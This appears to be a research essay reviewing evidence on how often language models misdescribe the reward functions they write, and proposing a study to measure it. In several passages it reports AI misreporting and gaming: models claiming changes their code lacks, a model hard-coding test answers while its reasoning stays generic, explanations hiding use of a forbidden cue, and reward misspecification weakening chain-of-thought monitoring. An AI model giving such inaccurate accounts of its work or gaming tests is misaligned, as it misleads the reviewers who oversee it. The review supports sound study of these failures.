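Nobody seems to have measured how often language models misdescribe the reward code they write. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that takes a sample of generated reward functions and checks their explanations against the code, claim by claim. *LocusRL* (2026), a paper on language-model rewards in competitive games, lists several recent audits of rewards and objectives. Some look for goals that a model conceals and others reconstruct the reward behind a model's responses, but the paper describes none of them as comparing comments with reward code.

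The closest figures are counts of failed reward functions or of inaccurate descriptions of other software. Neither directly gives an error rate for explanations of reward code.

### The 2026 audit of failed rewards

Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring how often explanations and reward code disagree. In their system, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function and an agent trains on it briefly, for 500 attempts in the grid-world puzzles or 200 in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. If the agent succeeds in fewer than 95% of attempts, the model revises the function, up to three times. The researchers sampled 49 functions that had been sent for revision in these runs and labelled each with its main fault.

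Most had one of two faults. One was reward flooding, where repeated bonuses outweigh the goal. The other, "semantic/API misunderstanding", means that the model got the environment wrong. It might treat action 0 as a step to the left when that action only turns the agent, or read a field that the environment doesn't provide. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same functions:

| Main fault, according to Wang and colleagues | Functions | Same label from Sonnet 4.6 |
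|---|---|---|
| Reward flooding | 23 | 15 |
| Semantic or API misunderstanding | 17 | 17 |
| Other, rare or mixed | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 49 | 35 (71.4%) |

When Sonnet chose one of the two main labels, it was right 32 times out of 34. But it put eight flooding cases in the rare or mixed categories, so using its labels alone would have given a count of 16 functions with flooding (33%) instead of 23 (47%). The reference labels may also be wrong, since Wang and colleagues assigned them themselves and had no independent human labels to compare them with.

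These percentages don't describe reward functions in general, because the sample excludes functions that did well in the short trial. It may also include some functions by mistake. The system warns of reward hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The simulated walking tasks have no success criterion, so their success rate was always zero. Their average reward was around 2,000, so the warning appeared in every round. If the sample includes functions from those runs, some were sent for revision because of a fault in the detector.

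### Better rewards without a correct diagnosis

The same paper tests what kind of feedback the model needs to repair a reward. In DoorKey-8×8, a key-and-door puzzle on an eight-by-eight grid, agents with no added reward solved 2.3% of their last 100 attempts. Agents trained on Haiku's unrevised functions averaged 58.3%. Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on this puzzle and on a harder one, KeyCorridor, with about ten runs of each:

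| Feedback to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same numbers and a fixed list of failure types | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The numbers, the list and a diagnosis of the current function | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On DoorKey-8×8, the full feedback beat the numbers alone by 29 points, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 53.5. The diagnosis may have contributed little. Its gain over the fixed list was 10 points, but the interval runs from −1.8 to 30.3, and one bad run with the fixed list accounts for almost all of the gain. That run solved 1% of its attempts, and the other nine must have averaged about 97%.

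A fixed list contains nothing about the specific reward function being revised, so Haiku could write much better rewards without a correct diagnosis of the previous one. A wrong diagnosis may even have done harm. When Wang and colleagues switched off the reward-hacking detector, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, though they ran each version only three times and results on this puzzle vary a lot.

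When a model successfully revises a reward function, its success may come more from a general warning against bonuses at every step than from reading the function correctly.

### Failed rewards with true explanations

A rate of failed rewards is not a rate of false explanations, because all four combinations can occur. The two explanations in the bottom row are hypothetical:

| | Explanation correct | Explanation wrong |
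|---|---|---|
| Agent learns the task | Eureka's drawer reward, with its plain headings | Eureka's hand reward, whose comment gives the wrong range |
| Agent fails | "Adds 0.02 for each step forward", beside a bonus that makes the agent walk in circles | "Rewards moving left", beside a bonus for turning left |

Knowing that half of a model's rewards fail would leave the share of false explanations anywhere between none and all.

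An auditor could use the labels to start with the 17 functions attributed to a misunderstanding of the environment. A misunderstanding is more likely than flooding to produce a false comment, because the model will probably describe what it thinks action 0 does. But a comment that said only "bonus for action 0" would still be true, so the auditor would have to read the comments, which the published labels don't cover.

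### How often people write the wrong reward

People also write rewards that fail. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

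Booth and colleagues say a reward function encodes the task if its best policy matches the best policy for a reward that just counts the steps without hunger. By that definition, 53% of the experts (presumably 16 people) wrote a reward function that didn't encode the task.

An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose an expert gives the agent 1 whenever it isn't hungry, 0.7 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both. If food and water are in opposite corners of a four-by-four grid, six moves apart, the best policy is never to eat, although the ranking looks sensible. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns 0.7 per step. An agent that goes for food earns 0.7 on each of the six steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating before it gets thirsty, nothing on the six steps back to the water, and 0.7 for drinking. That comes to 14.9 over 23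 steps, or 0.65 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food.

Booth and colleagues found that experts typically treated the reward as a rating of how good each action is in its situation, while the learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time. A comment based on the experts' view will often describe a term's own value correctly but be wrong about how the trained policy behaves.

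The 53% is not a benchmark for Haiku, because Booth and colleagues judged the best possible policy, whereas Wang and colleagues measured success after limited training on other tasks. The sample was also only 30 people, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 70%. The figure counts wrong rewards, not wrong descriptions of them, so it is not a human error rate for explanations. It does show that even experts commonly write faulty rewards for a simple world.

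Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward to the learning algorithm or settings they had chosen, so it worked less well with others. An explanation such as "This term teaches the agent to drink first" could therefore be true with one algorithm but not another.

### Descriptions of other code

A large study measured how often explanations and code disagree in a related task, writing pull requests. A pull request proposes a change to a software project and contains the new code and a description for human reviewers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five AI coding agents and classed 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, as highly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

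Their automatic score would miss most of the errors in Eureka's reward code. It checks whether the description's length fits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions were among those changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. GPT-4's description of its angular-velocity penalty would pass all three checks, because none of them tests whether an exponential rises or falls.

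On 600 pull requests that two people had also judged, the score flagged 55% of the inconsistent descriptions, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were inconsistent. Gong and colleagues drew the 600 evenly from different score ranges, agents and types of task, so these percentages may not hold for the full set and may not give a valid correction to the 1.7%. They also treated partly accurate descriptions as consistent when they calculated the 1.7%.

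The types of error are more informative for reward code. Of 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly inconsistent with the code, 45.4% claimed changes that the code didn't contain, and 22.0% left out significant changes. GPT-4 made both errors when it described its fourth version of the humanoid reward.

### The Eureka cases by kind of claim

The next table sorts the main cases from Ma and colleagues' transcripts by the kind of claim GPT-4 made, with a row for its interpretations of training results.

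| Kind of claim | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable used | Hand: `rotation_temp`; humanoid: jumping | Humanoid: joints at limit | Humanoid: forward speed, upright torso, torso height | Humanoid: two leg terms, probably wrong |
| Direction | Hand: penalty for fast turning | Humanoid: penalty for a low torso | Drawer: distance and opening terms; PushBlock: both goals | |
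| Range | Hand: orientation difference | | Kettle: rescaled finger distances | |
| Relative importance | Kettle: "balance" | Humanoid: "balance" | | |
| Predicted behaviour | | | | Humanoid: upright posture, less hopping; hand: stable spinning |
| What was changed | Catch: rotation and distance terms; humanoid: larger torso reward | | Kettle: exponential and weights | |
| Training results | Catch: improving success; hand: similar minimum and mean | | Catch: no progress on rotation; kettle: small pouring term | Humanoid: posture had little impact |

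The predictions about behaviour are all unsettled because Ma and colleagues published no training runs without these terms. Simple arithmetic or a look at the observation code or the log was usually enough to settle the other rows.

The share of wrong entries in these transcripts can't be used as an error rate, because Ma and colleagues chose the transcripts to illustrate features of their system, and a reader checking them will notice a reversed penalty sooner than a dozen correct headings. The pull requests show how much selection can matter. People judged 432 of the 974 descriptions they read (44%) to be partly or wholly inconsistent, but 374 of the 974 were included because the automatic score had flagged them. The same project's estimate for clear inconsistency across all pull requests is 1.7%.

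Repeated errors are also hard to count. The faulty jumping penalty appears in four versions of the humanoid reward, each time with the same comment, so it could count as one error or four.

Selecting candidates by task score also changes the mix of errors. Suppose 40% of candidates contain a coding mistake that makes the comment false, and the mistake halves a candidate's chance of winning. Only 25% of the winners will contain it. If those 40% instead have working code and a wrong comment, selection leaves the rate at 40%. Published winners would then make the model look better at coding than it is, but no better at commenting on code that works.

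All the cases also come from the 2023 version of GPT-4. They suggest that its error rate wasn't tiny, since Ma and colleagues didn't pick the transcripts for their errors and apparently didn't notice them. If GPT-4 had misdescribed one term in a thousand, finding this many errors in a few transcripts would have been extremely unlikely. But the cases are consistent with a wide range of higher rates.

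### A study that could measure the rate

A direct study should randomly sample the model's functions before anyone trains on them or discards those that crash. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, automatic checks accepted 80 functions from DeepSeek V4 Pro and rejected 29 attempts. An audit of only the accepted functions would miss anything the model wrote about the rejected attempts. The sample should also include revised functions, both winning and losing, because a first version has no changes for the model to describe.

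Someone who hasn't seen the code should then split each explanation into claims and mark the vague ones. This person needs to know which term each comment belongs to, but the term's name is enough.

Two raters should next score each claim against the code without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement between them flatters the study when most claims are correct, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa,

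$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If each rater marks 80% of claims correct, they will agree on 68% by chance alone, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.69. The two people who judged Gong and colleagues' 600 pull requests reached 0.892, but they had just three broad categories to choose from.

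Reward code is easy to misread, even for people who know it well. Wang and colleagues first wrote that the progress tracking in Haiku's final reward function guided exploration, but in their October version they wrote that it resets the state used to compute a penalty for standing still. If so, the tracking could affect the reward by postponing the penalty, but it isn't a bonus for progress. Raters who disagree about a term should run it on a few inputs before they settle on an answer.

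The study should also score each claim at the level it describes, which may be the term's own value, the total reward or the trained policy. Predictions about behaviour take the most computation to check. With ten training runs that include a term and ten that leave it out, each prediction needs 20 runs, so 246 predictions need 4,920. That is less than half the number of candidates Eureka generated in its main experiments, and terms from the same function can share the ten runs that include every term, which reduces the total. The study should fix the learning algorithm in advance, because many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that suited only one algorithm.

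### How many claims it would need

If the true error rate is a proportion $p$ and the claims are independent, estimating it within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

claims. For a rate of 20% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 246. A rarer error needs a tighter margin to be worth reporting. If the rate were 2%, close to the figure for pull requests, estimating it within 1 point would take 753 claims.

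Claims from the same function are not independent. If GPT-4 mistakes a waist joint for a leg, the variable name, the comment and the summary can all be wrong for the same reason. The usual correction multiplies $n$ by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of claims per function and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors cluster. At $\rho = 0$, one false claim gives no hint about the others in its function. At $\rho = 1$, they are all right or all wrong together. For the 20% rate, the requirements are:

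| Claims per function | $\rho$ | Claims needed | Functions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 308 | 52 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 492 | 82 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 861 | 144 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 382 | 32 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 787 | 66 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1,599 | 134 |

When errors cluster strongly within functions, extracting more claims from each function adds work but little precision. At $\rho = 0.5$, going from 6 to 12 claims per function nearly doubles the rating work but reduces the number of functions needed by only ten. Nobody knows $\rho$ for reward code, so a small pilot would have to estimate it. These numbers apply to one rate at a time. To estimate rates for claims about direction and claims about changes with the same precision, a study needs enough claims of each type.

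Clustering also affects how many functions contain a false claim, which matters to engineers because they usually read whole functions. With six claims per function and a 20% error rate per claim, 74% of functions would contain at least one false claim if errors were independent, but only 20% would if the claims in each function were either all true or all false. The study should report the share of functions with at least one false claim beside the error rate per claim.

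Functions written for the same task may share errors too. Wang and colleagues suggest that picking the best of three independent candidates did less well on KeyCorridor because the candidates often had the same flaws. In the worst case, where everything a model writes about a task is either all right or all wrong, researchers could estimate a 20% rate from Eureka's 29 tasks only to within about 15 percentage points, however many functions they read. Adding tasks would then improve the estimate more than adding functions.

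## Why a model can misdescribe code it has just written

When a language model summarises a reward function it has just written, the code is still in its context, along with the task and any plan it wrote beforehand. Even so, GPT-4 described a penalty that shrinks at high speed as a penalty on high speed. At least four causes could produce errors like this, and each should produce them in different places.

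| Possible cause | Text before the code | Text after the code | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't carry out its plan | Right about the aim, wrong about the code | Right, if the model reads the code | Describing the code after writing it |
| The model repeats the task or the variable names | Not affected | Wrong in a way that fits the task or the names | Neutral names and no task description |
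| The model misjudges the mathematics or the environment | Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Computed values, better documentation |
| Training favoured text that sounds right | Errors make the code look better | Errors make the code look better | Training on explanations that someone checked |

A comment above a line works like a short plan, and one at the end of a line like a short summary. No published experiment appears to separate these causes for reward code, so most of the evidence comes from models writing other programs or answering questions.

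### Plans that the code does not carry out

Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, had four small open models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) write C++ functions from public requirements documents and give three to six steps of reasoning before each function. The researchers searched the reasoning for words that suggest a planned check, such as "validate" or "null", and searched the code for anything that looked like a check. They tested each requirement with both an ordinary prompt and one that asked for secure code.

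| | Ordinary prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Functions analysed | 1,982 | 2,020 |
| Functions whose reasoning mentions a check | 966 | 1,372 |
| Share of those with no check found in the code | 66.5% | 50.1% |
| Share of the other functions that do contain a check | 12.9% | 16.7% |

One function was supposed to validate the HTML of a website. In its reasoning, the model described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named two libraries to use, but the code it wrote contained only comments and `return true`.

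The percentages are rough. The search treats the word "ensure" as describing a check, so it would count "ensure the function returns the total" as a described check that is missing from the code. Mahmud and colleagues dropped "ensure" from their other word lists after two annotators rejected it, but kept it in this one. The search also accepts any check in the code, even if it is not the one the model described, so it undercounts missing checks. Nobody verified this measure by hand.

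The secure prompt produced more promises and more checks. About 32% of all the functions had a promise without a check under the ordinary prompt, and about 34% did under the secure prompt. A promise was therefore more likely to have a matching check under the secure prompt, but promises without one were about as common across all the functions.

Larger models have the same problem, though it's hard to say how often. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, gave models C programs with inefficiencies that a compiler doesn't remove by itself. Nine models, including several versions of Gemini, committed to the expected optimisation in 90% to 96% of their reasoning traces. A program that examines the code's structure found the optimisation missing in 24% to 39% of those cases, while a language model judge found it missing in 7% to 28%.

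The two methods often disagreed about which cases had failed. For one model, QwQ-32B, they gave almost identical rates of 24.4% and 23.8%, but the kappa between them was only 0.08. These figures imply that the judge confirmed about 30% of the program's findings, compared with the 24% expected by chance. Lu and colleagues call the range exploratory.

They also tested whether models fail because they pick the wrong plan. When 22 models had to find the optimisation themselves, 35.5% of their attempts were correct programs that contained it. When the prompt named the exact optimisation, the figure rose only to 45.6%. The true rates are higher because the checking program misses some valid versions, but writing the code seems to be difficult even when the plan is given. The models did worst at changing how a program stores its data (34%) and much better at removing redundant computation (62%),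 which usually takes only a local edit.

A reward term is usually only a line or two, so failures of this kind may be rarer in reward code. But a model can fail to carry out a plan even when it only has to change one number. When GPT-4 revised the reward for the two-handed catching task, it wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation, then halved the rotation coefficient.

A model can reason correctly and still write faulty code. *Are They All Good?* (2025) examined 210 pairs of reasoning and code, and in 18.5% of them the reasoning was correct but the code had errors. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), annotators found steps that didn't follow from earlier ones in only 7.5% of tasks. The two studies used different models and problems, but they suggest that a reviewer who checks whether a plan is coherent will miss many of the faults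 in the code.

Unexecuted plans can't be the only cause, because they wouldn't explain errors in summaries written after the code. GPT-4 described the angular-velocity penalty incorrectly in the same way before and after writing the code, so it either wrote the summary without reading the code or misunderstood what it read.

### Summaries that follow the task or the names

A model can write a believable summary without working out what the code does, because the task, the plan and the variable names suggest what the code should do. GPT-4's claim that `rotation_temp` scales the orientation reward fits this explanation. The name suggests scaling, and Eureka prompts the model to include a temperature variable, but the formula never uses the variable.

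Researchers have tested models' summaries by making a round trip from code to description and back. An early example is IdentityChain, by Min and colleagues. As *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) describes it, a model writes code from a human description, summarises that code and writes new code from the summary, and the researchers compare how well the two programs work. *InverseCoder* (2024) uses a similar test on short programming problems. If $M$ stands for writing code and $M^{-1}$ for summarising it, a model passes on problem $x$ when

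$$M(M^{-1}(M(x))) = M(x),$$

where the equals sign means that the two programs behave alike. The InverseCoder models passed more often than the models they were built on, which suggests that the older models lost information between writing code and summarising it.

A round trip can miss the errors that matter in reward code. Suppose GPT-4 had to rewrite the function from only its own summary, which says that the function penalises turning speeds above a threshold. If it wrote a penalty that grows with speed, the difference between the two functions would expose the error. If it repeated its mistake with the exponential, the functions would match and the wrong summary would pass. A correct summary can also fail. "Penalises turning speeds just above 5" is true of GPT-4's code, but nobody could recover the coefficient of 10 from it.

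Asking the model to check its answer may not help. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) uses a stricter round-trip test, in which the model must reverse a program's computation and recover the exact input. Letting models reflect on their answers and correct them did not eliminate the failures.

A more direct test would change the names in the code but keep the formula the same. If `angvel_penalty_temp` became `x2` and the prompt no longer mentioned spinning an object, a model that had relied on the names would have to read the formula or guess. If its summary changed, the names must have influenced the original summary.

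In an experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, asking for secure code raised the share of reasoning steps about security from 7.1% to 18.1%, while the share that referred to specific code fell from 46.5% to 38.2%. The share about security rose by 9.8 percentage points for requirements that involved matters such as passwords or files and by 11.2 points for the rest. That difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the prompt had more effect where security mattered more. Asking for a "safe" reward function might likewise produce more comments about safety, regardless of what its terms compute.

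### Mistakes about the mathematics or the environment

A model can also read every line of its code and still misdescribe the result. GPT-4 may have misinterpreted $e^{-10(s-5)}$ as increasing with the speed $s$. It would then have described the penalty wrongly before and after writing the code, with both descriptions faithful to that misinterpretation. It could also have produced the same descriptions by repeating its plan without reading the code, so we can't tell from the transcript which happened. One test would be to give GPT-4 only the formula in a new conversation and ask for its values at speeds of 5.1 and 6. A correct answer would suggest that GPT-4 could have described the penalty correctly but hadn't worked it out.

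A model can give one correct value for a formula without understanding the formula. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model predicting a program's return value can lose track of the variables halfway through and still guess correctly. A training method that scores only the final answer gives that guess full credit. The paper's model, CodeThinker, states the variables' values after each block of code, so an automatic check can find where it goes wrong.

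A model that checked GPT-4's other orientation term, $\min(x, 1-x)$, only at 1, 0.9 and 0.6 would find nothing wrong with the comment or the name, because the errors show only when $x$ is below 0.5.

Mistakes about the environment are different because the model may lack the information it needs. *Are They All Good?* also analysed 1,023 failed programs and classed 53.6% of the causes of poor reasoning as external to the model, mainly unclear requirements and missing context. Better documentation of the joints could have prevented the errors in GPT-4's leg terms for the humanoid, but GPT-4 already had the information it needed to avoid the error in the jumping penalty.

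### Training that favours explanations that sound right

Companies usually train chat models on judgements about which of two answers is better. The judge is often a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer. If the judge doesn't run the code, a convincing wrong explanation can score as highly as a correct one.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested a version of this problem with Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model received algebra questions with a "math book" that contained the solution, and was told not to use the solution. In a second task, it chose a pronoun for a sentence about someone's profession and had to avoid stereotypes. The reward model received only the question and the response, so it could penalise a response that admitted using the solution but couldn't detect one that used the solution without saying so.

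In one experiment, Llama wrote 16 responses to each algebra question with the solution in the prompt, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. Compared with a single response, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from picking better answers in general. The advantage from having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, but it was still large and rarely mentioned in the responses.

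The researchers also trained Llama on the reward models' preferences. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the forbidden cue even though the model's answer followed the cue and changed when they removed it.

| Training | Unfaithful, algebra | Unfaithful, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training by the researchers | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Preferences of the smaller reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
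| Preferences of the larger reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Larger reward model, told when the cue had mattered | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The harm was clear in only one of the four comparisons, the pronoun task with the larger reward model. For the last row, Ferreira and colleagues removed the cue from each question and compared Llama's answers. If only the original answer followed the cue, they added a sentence to the response to disclose that Llama had used the cue. With this addition, the larger reward model no longer made explanations less faithful than they were at the start.

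When models learn to write code, their reasoning can similarly fail to mention what the code does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small model, Gemma 3 4B, trained on programming problems whose tests it could see. The model often stored the expected answers in a lookup table, while its reasoning contained only generic remarks about debugging. Yan and Hewitt also found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) that models trained on a faulty reward keep reasoning about the stated task while optimizing their outputs for the reward.

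These models had learned a behaviour that conflicted with their instructions, so they may have had a reason to conceal it. GPT-4 had no obvious reason to conceal that its penalty shrinks with speed. Its errors also don't consistently make its code look better. In the kettle task, it didn't mention what was probably its most useful change. Pressure to sound good would more easily explain why GPT-4 claims to have done what the user asked, such as making the humanoid use both legs equally, when the code does something else.

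### Experiments on models' explanations of their own answers

Many more studies have examined how models explain their answers than how they explain their code. The largest recent one had fairly favourable results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each model would say about a similar patient, once with its explanation and once without. The study used 7,000 such pairs of patients, drawn from the same real datasets and differing in at most two details.

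The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered,

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If they are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have delivered 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so all of their explanations helped on average.

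About 7% of explanations from frontier models, and up to about 15% from the smallest models, misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so any competent model that sees the question and the answer can supply most of what makes an explanation useful for prediction.

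Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked for what explanations leave out. They used GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured how far each change shifted the answers, and compared that with how often the explanations cited the concept. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the model has to say which of them is generally incompetent. For GPT-4o the results were:

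| Concept | Effect on the answers (0 means none) | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, it frequently chose the man who was asking for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth probably triggered a caution that GPT-4o had learned in training but didn't mention in its explanation.

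Over 30 questions of this type, the correlation between a concept's effect on the answer and how often explanations mentioned it was 0.56 for GPT-4o, with a 90% interval from 0.24 to 0.86. On 30 medical questions it was 0.34, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.65. The intervals for the three models overlap, so the study can't rank them. More usefully, it found that both GPT models cited people's behaviour whether or not it had affected the answer. People expect answers to be based on such reasons, much as they expect a posture term to keep a robot upright.

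Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests can establish faithfulness, because models' answers are unstable, asking for an explanation can change the answer, and artificial questions may contain patterns that a model exploits. The concern about artificial questions applies to Matton and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write the altered questions and then tested GPT-4o on them. It applies less to Mayne and colleagues, who used real records. Both groups accounted for randomness. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 responses, and Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would score 78% and 91% for two open models, whose actual scores were 36% and 35%. Random variation therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The criticism is also narrower than it looks, because Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss tests based on predicting a model's behaviour.

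### What applies to reward code

The 7% rate of misleading explanations comes from a study in which predictors had to guess how a neural network would answer, so it doesn't estimate how many comments on reward code are false. A model's explanation of its answer can fail because the model lacks information about what influenced the answer, but a model doesn't need that information to describe a reward term.

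Running the code to check a description avoids most of the objections to tests of faithfulness. A typical reward function returns the same number for the same inputs, however the engineer worded the prompt. Its output can't come from prior training instead of its inputs, as a language model's can. Randomness becomes a problem only when the claim is about the trained robot.

The prediction test would instead be useful for checking whether a model's stated reasons help predict what it will write next. In the earlier example of a penalty meant to spare a robot's motors, researchers could change how easily the motors wear out and ask other models to predict, with and without the explanation, whether the model that wrote the penalty will keep it.

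## Whether the explanations help or mislead human reviewers

Someone reviewing reward code may want to understand the intended design, find an error, predict what the trained robot will do, or decide whether to accept the code. The same explanation can help with some of these tasks and hinder others. For example, GPT-4's summary of its angular-velocity penalty describes a penalty on fast turning, but the formula gives a penalty that shrinks as the object turns faster.

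| The reviewer's task | Summary only | Code only | Both, read carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the intended design | Learns that GPT-4 meant to discourage fast turning | Has to guess | Learns what GPT-4 meant |
| Find an error | Has nothing to check | May take the fading penalty for a deliberate choice | Sees that the two conflict |
| Predict the trained behaviour | Expects slow turning | Can work out that high speeds cost almost nothing | Can work out the same |
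| Decide whether to accept the code | Probably accepts | Could go either way | Probably asks for a correction |

The last column is based on a reviewer who reads patiently. A hurried reviewer may read the summary, glance at the exponential and see what the summary led them to expect. Whether an explanation helps or misleads therefore depends largely on how closely reviewers still read the code once they have the explanation.

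### Eureka's claim about human inspection

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka's reward code as "amenable to post-hoc human inspection and editing". They support this with a single side-by-side comparison of a Eureka reward and a human-written one for PushBlock, a task in which two simulated hands must push two blocks to separate goals. They don't report asking anyone to read either function.

The generated function looks easier, with 5 inputs to the human one's 39. But the human function also decides when an attempt ends and counts successes, which Eureka's doesn't have to do. Only 14 of its inputs affect the reward (two targets, two block handles and ten fingertips). When Ma and colleagues gave human-written rewards to GPT-4 in another experiment, they first removed the excess variables. Doing the same here would have made the comparison fairer.

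A comment in the human code is also misleading. It says that the total reward consists of position distance, orientation alignment, action regularisation, a success bonus and a fall penalty, but the function returns only terms based on distance and never uses the action penalty it calculates. The comment is probably left over from an earlier version, but the generated function does have the more accurate comments.

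Besides setting the two goals against each other, the code has what looks like a worse fault. It uses a single object position throughout and rewards both hands for staying near it. If that position belongs to one of the two blocks, the reward doesn't depend on the other block at all. The task score gives full marks only when both blocks are within 0.1 of their goals, and half marks when only the left one is.

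A reviewer who knows there are two blocks could quickly notice the problem from the short list of inputs, which supports the claim that the code is easy to inspect. But someone who reads only the comments probably won't notice it, because the comments refer to "the block" and sound sensible.

Reviewers may find some faults more easily than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at building rewards from them. If the same is true of reviewers, they would catch a missing block more often than an exponential that decays in the wrong direction. However, Ma and colleagues based their suggestion on how much Eureka improved on human-written rewards, and nobody in that experiment was reviewing code.

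### Judging videos instead of code

Eureka's user study didn't test whether people understood the code either. The 20 students, whose knowledge of reinforcement learning varied, only chose between two videos. Since they all compared the same two policies, the study shows that people preferred one way of running to another, but not that human feedback generally produces better rewards.

The humanoid that the students preferred had learned from the reward whose leg terms appear to read the waist joints. Their preference may well have been sensible, but a good-looking run didn't mean the comments were right.

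In Text2Reward's feedback experiments, Xie and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, acting as a general user who sees no code. One task was to stack cube A on cube B and let go. They sampled three reward functions written with a worked example and three without, then ran two rounds of feedback. The success rate for the functions written with an example rose from zero to nearly 100%, and the others improved less.

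The published transcript from this task shows how feedback can fix the behaviour and leave the code misdescribed. At first the robot stacked the cube but held on to it, and the feedback asked for it to let go. GPT-4's revision changed the rewards per step as follows:

| State of cube A | First version | After the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked and still, but held by the gripper | At most 3 | About 5 |
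| Stacked, still and released | 5 | 10 |

The robot now gains about 5 by letting go, up from 2 or a little more. But the revision also redefined `success`. The original definition required the gripper to have released the cube, as the instruction does, while the new one can be true when the robot is still holding the cube.

After the second round, the code also contains a comment about encouraging the robot to release a stable, stacked cube, and the line below it offers 3 points for doing so. That line appears to be inside a block that runs only while the gripper is holding the cube, so the robot can never collect the points. The extra 5 points higher up in the code encourage the release instead. Someone watching the video would see the robot let go and have no reason to suspect this.

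Another comment in the same version correctly describes the code as encouraging the robot to move closer to the target when it isn't grasping anything. This could have prompted a reviewer to question the code, since an empty gripper should be moving towards cube A instead. If cube A is 0.2 metres from its target, an empty gripper earns a reward of about 1.24 at either the cube or the target. The term may still do little harm, because grasping the cube earns much more.

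Xie and colleagues also judged six locomotion tasks by watching 100 attempts at each. They agreed that all 100 attempts at a back flip by a one-legged robot were successful. A comment in the reward code for this task describes a "penalty for touching the ground with something other than the foot". The code actually checks whether the top of the robot is below 1.25 or either of two joint angles is negative, and none of these measures contact with the ground. The video was good evidence that the robot had done the flip, but it couldn't show whether the comment described the code accurately.

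They did read code for a separate error analysis of 200 reward functions. They sorted the faults into wrong attributes, invented attributes, syntax or shape errors, and wrong packages. They classed as correct 87% of the functions written without an example and 90% of those written with one. But "correct" meant that the function ran without error, so a function offering a bonus that no robot can collect would still count as correct.

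### How people understand reward functions

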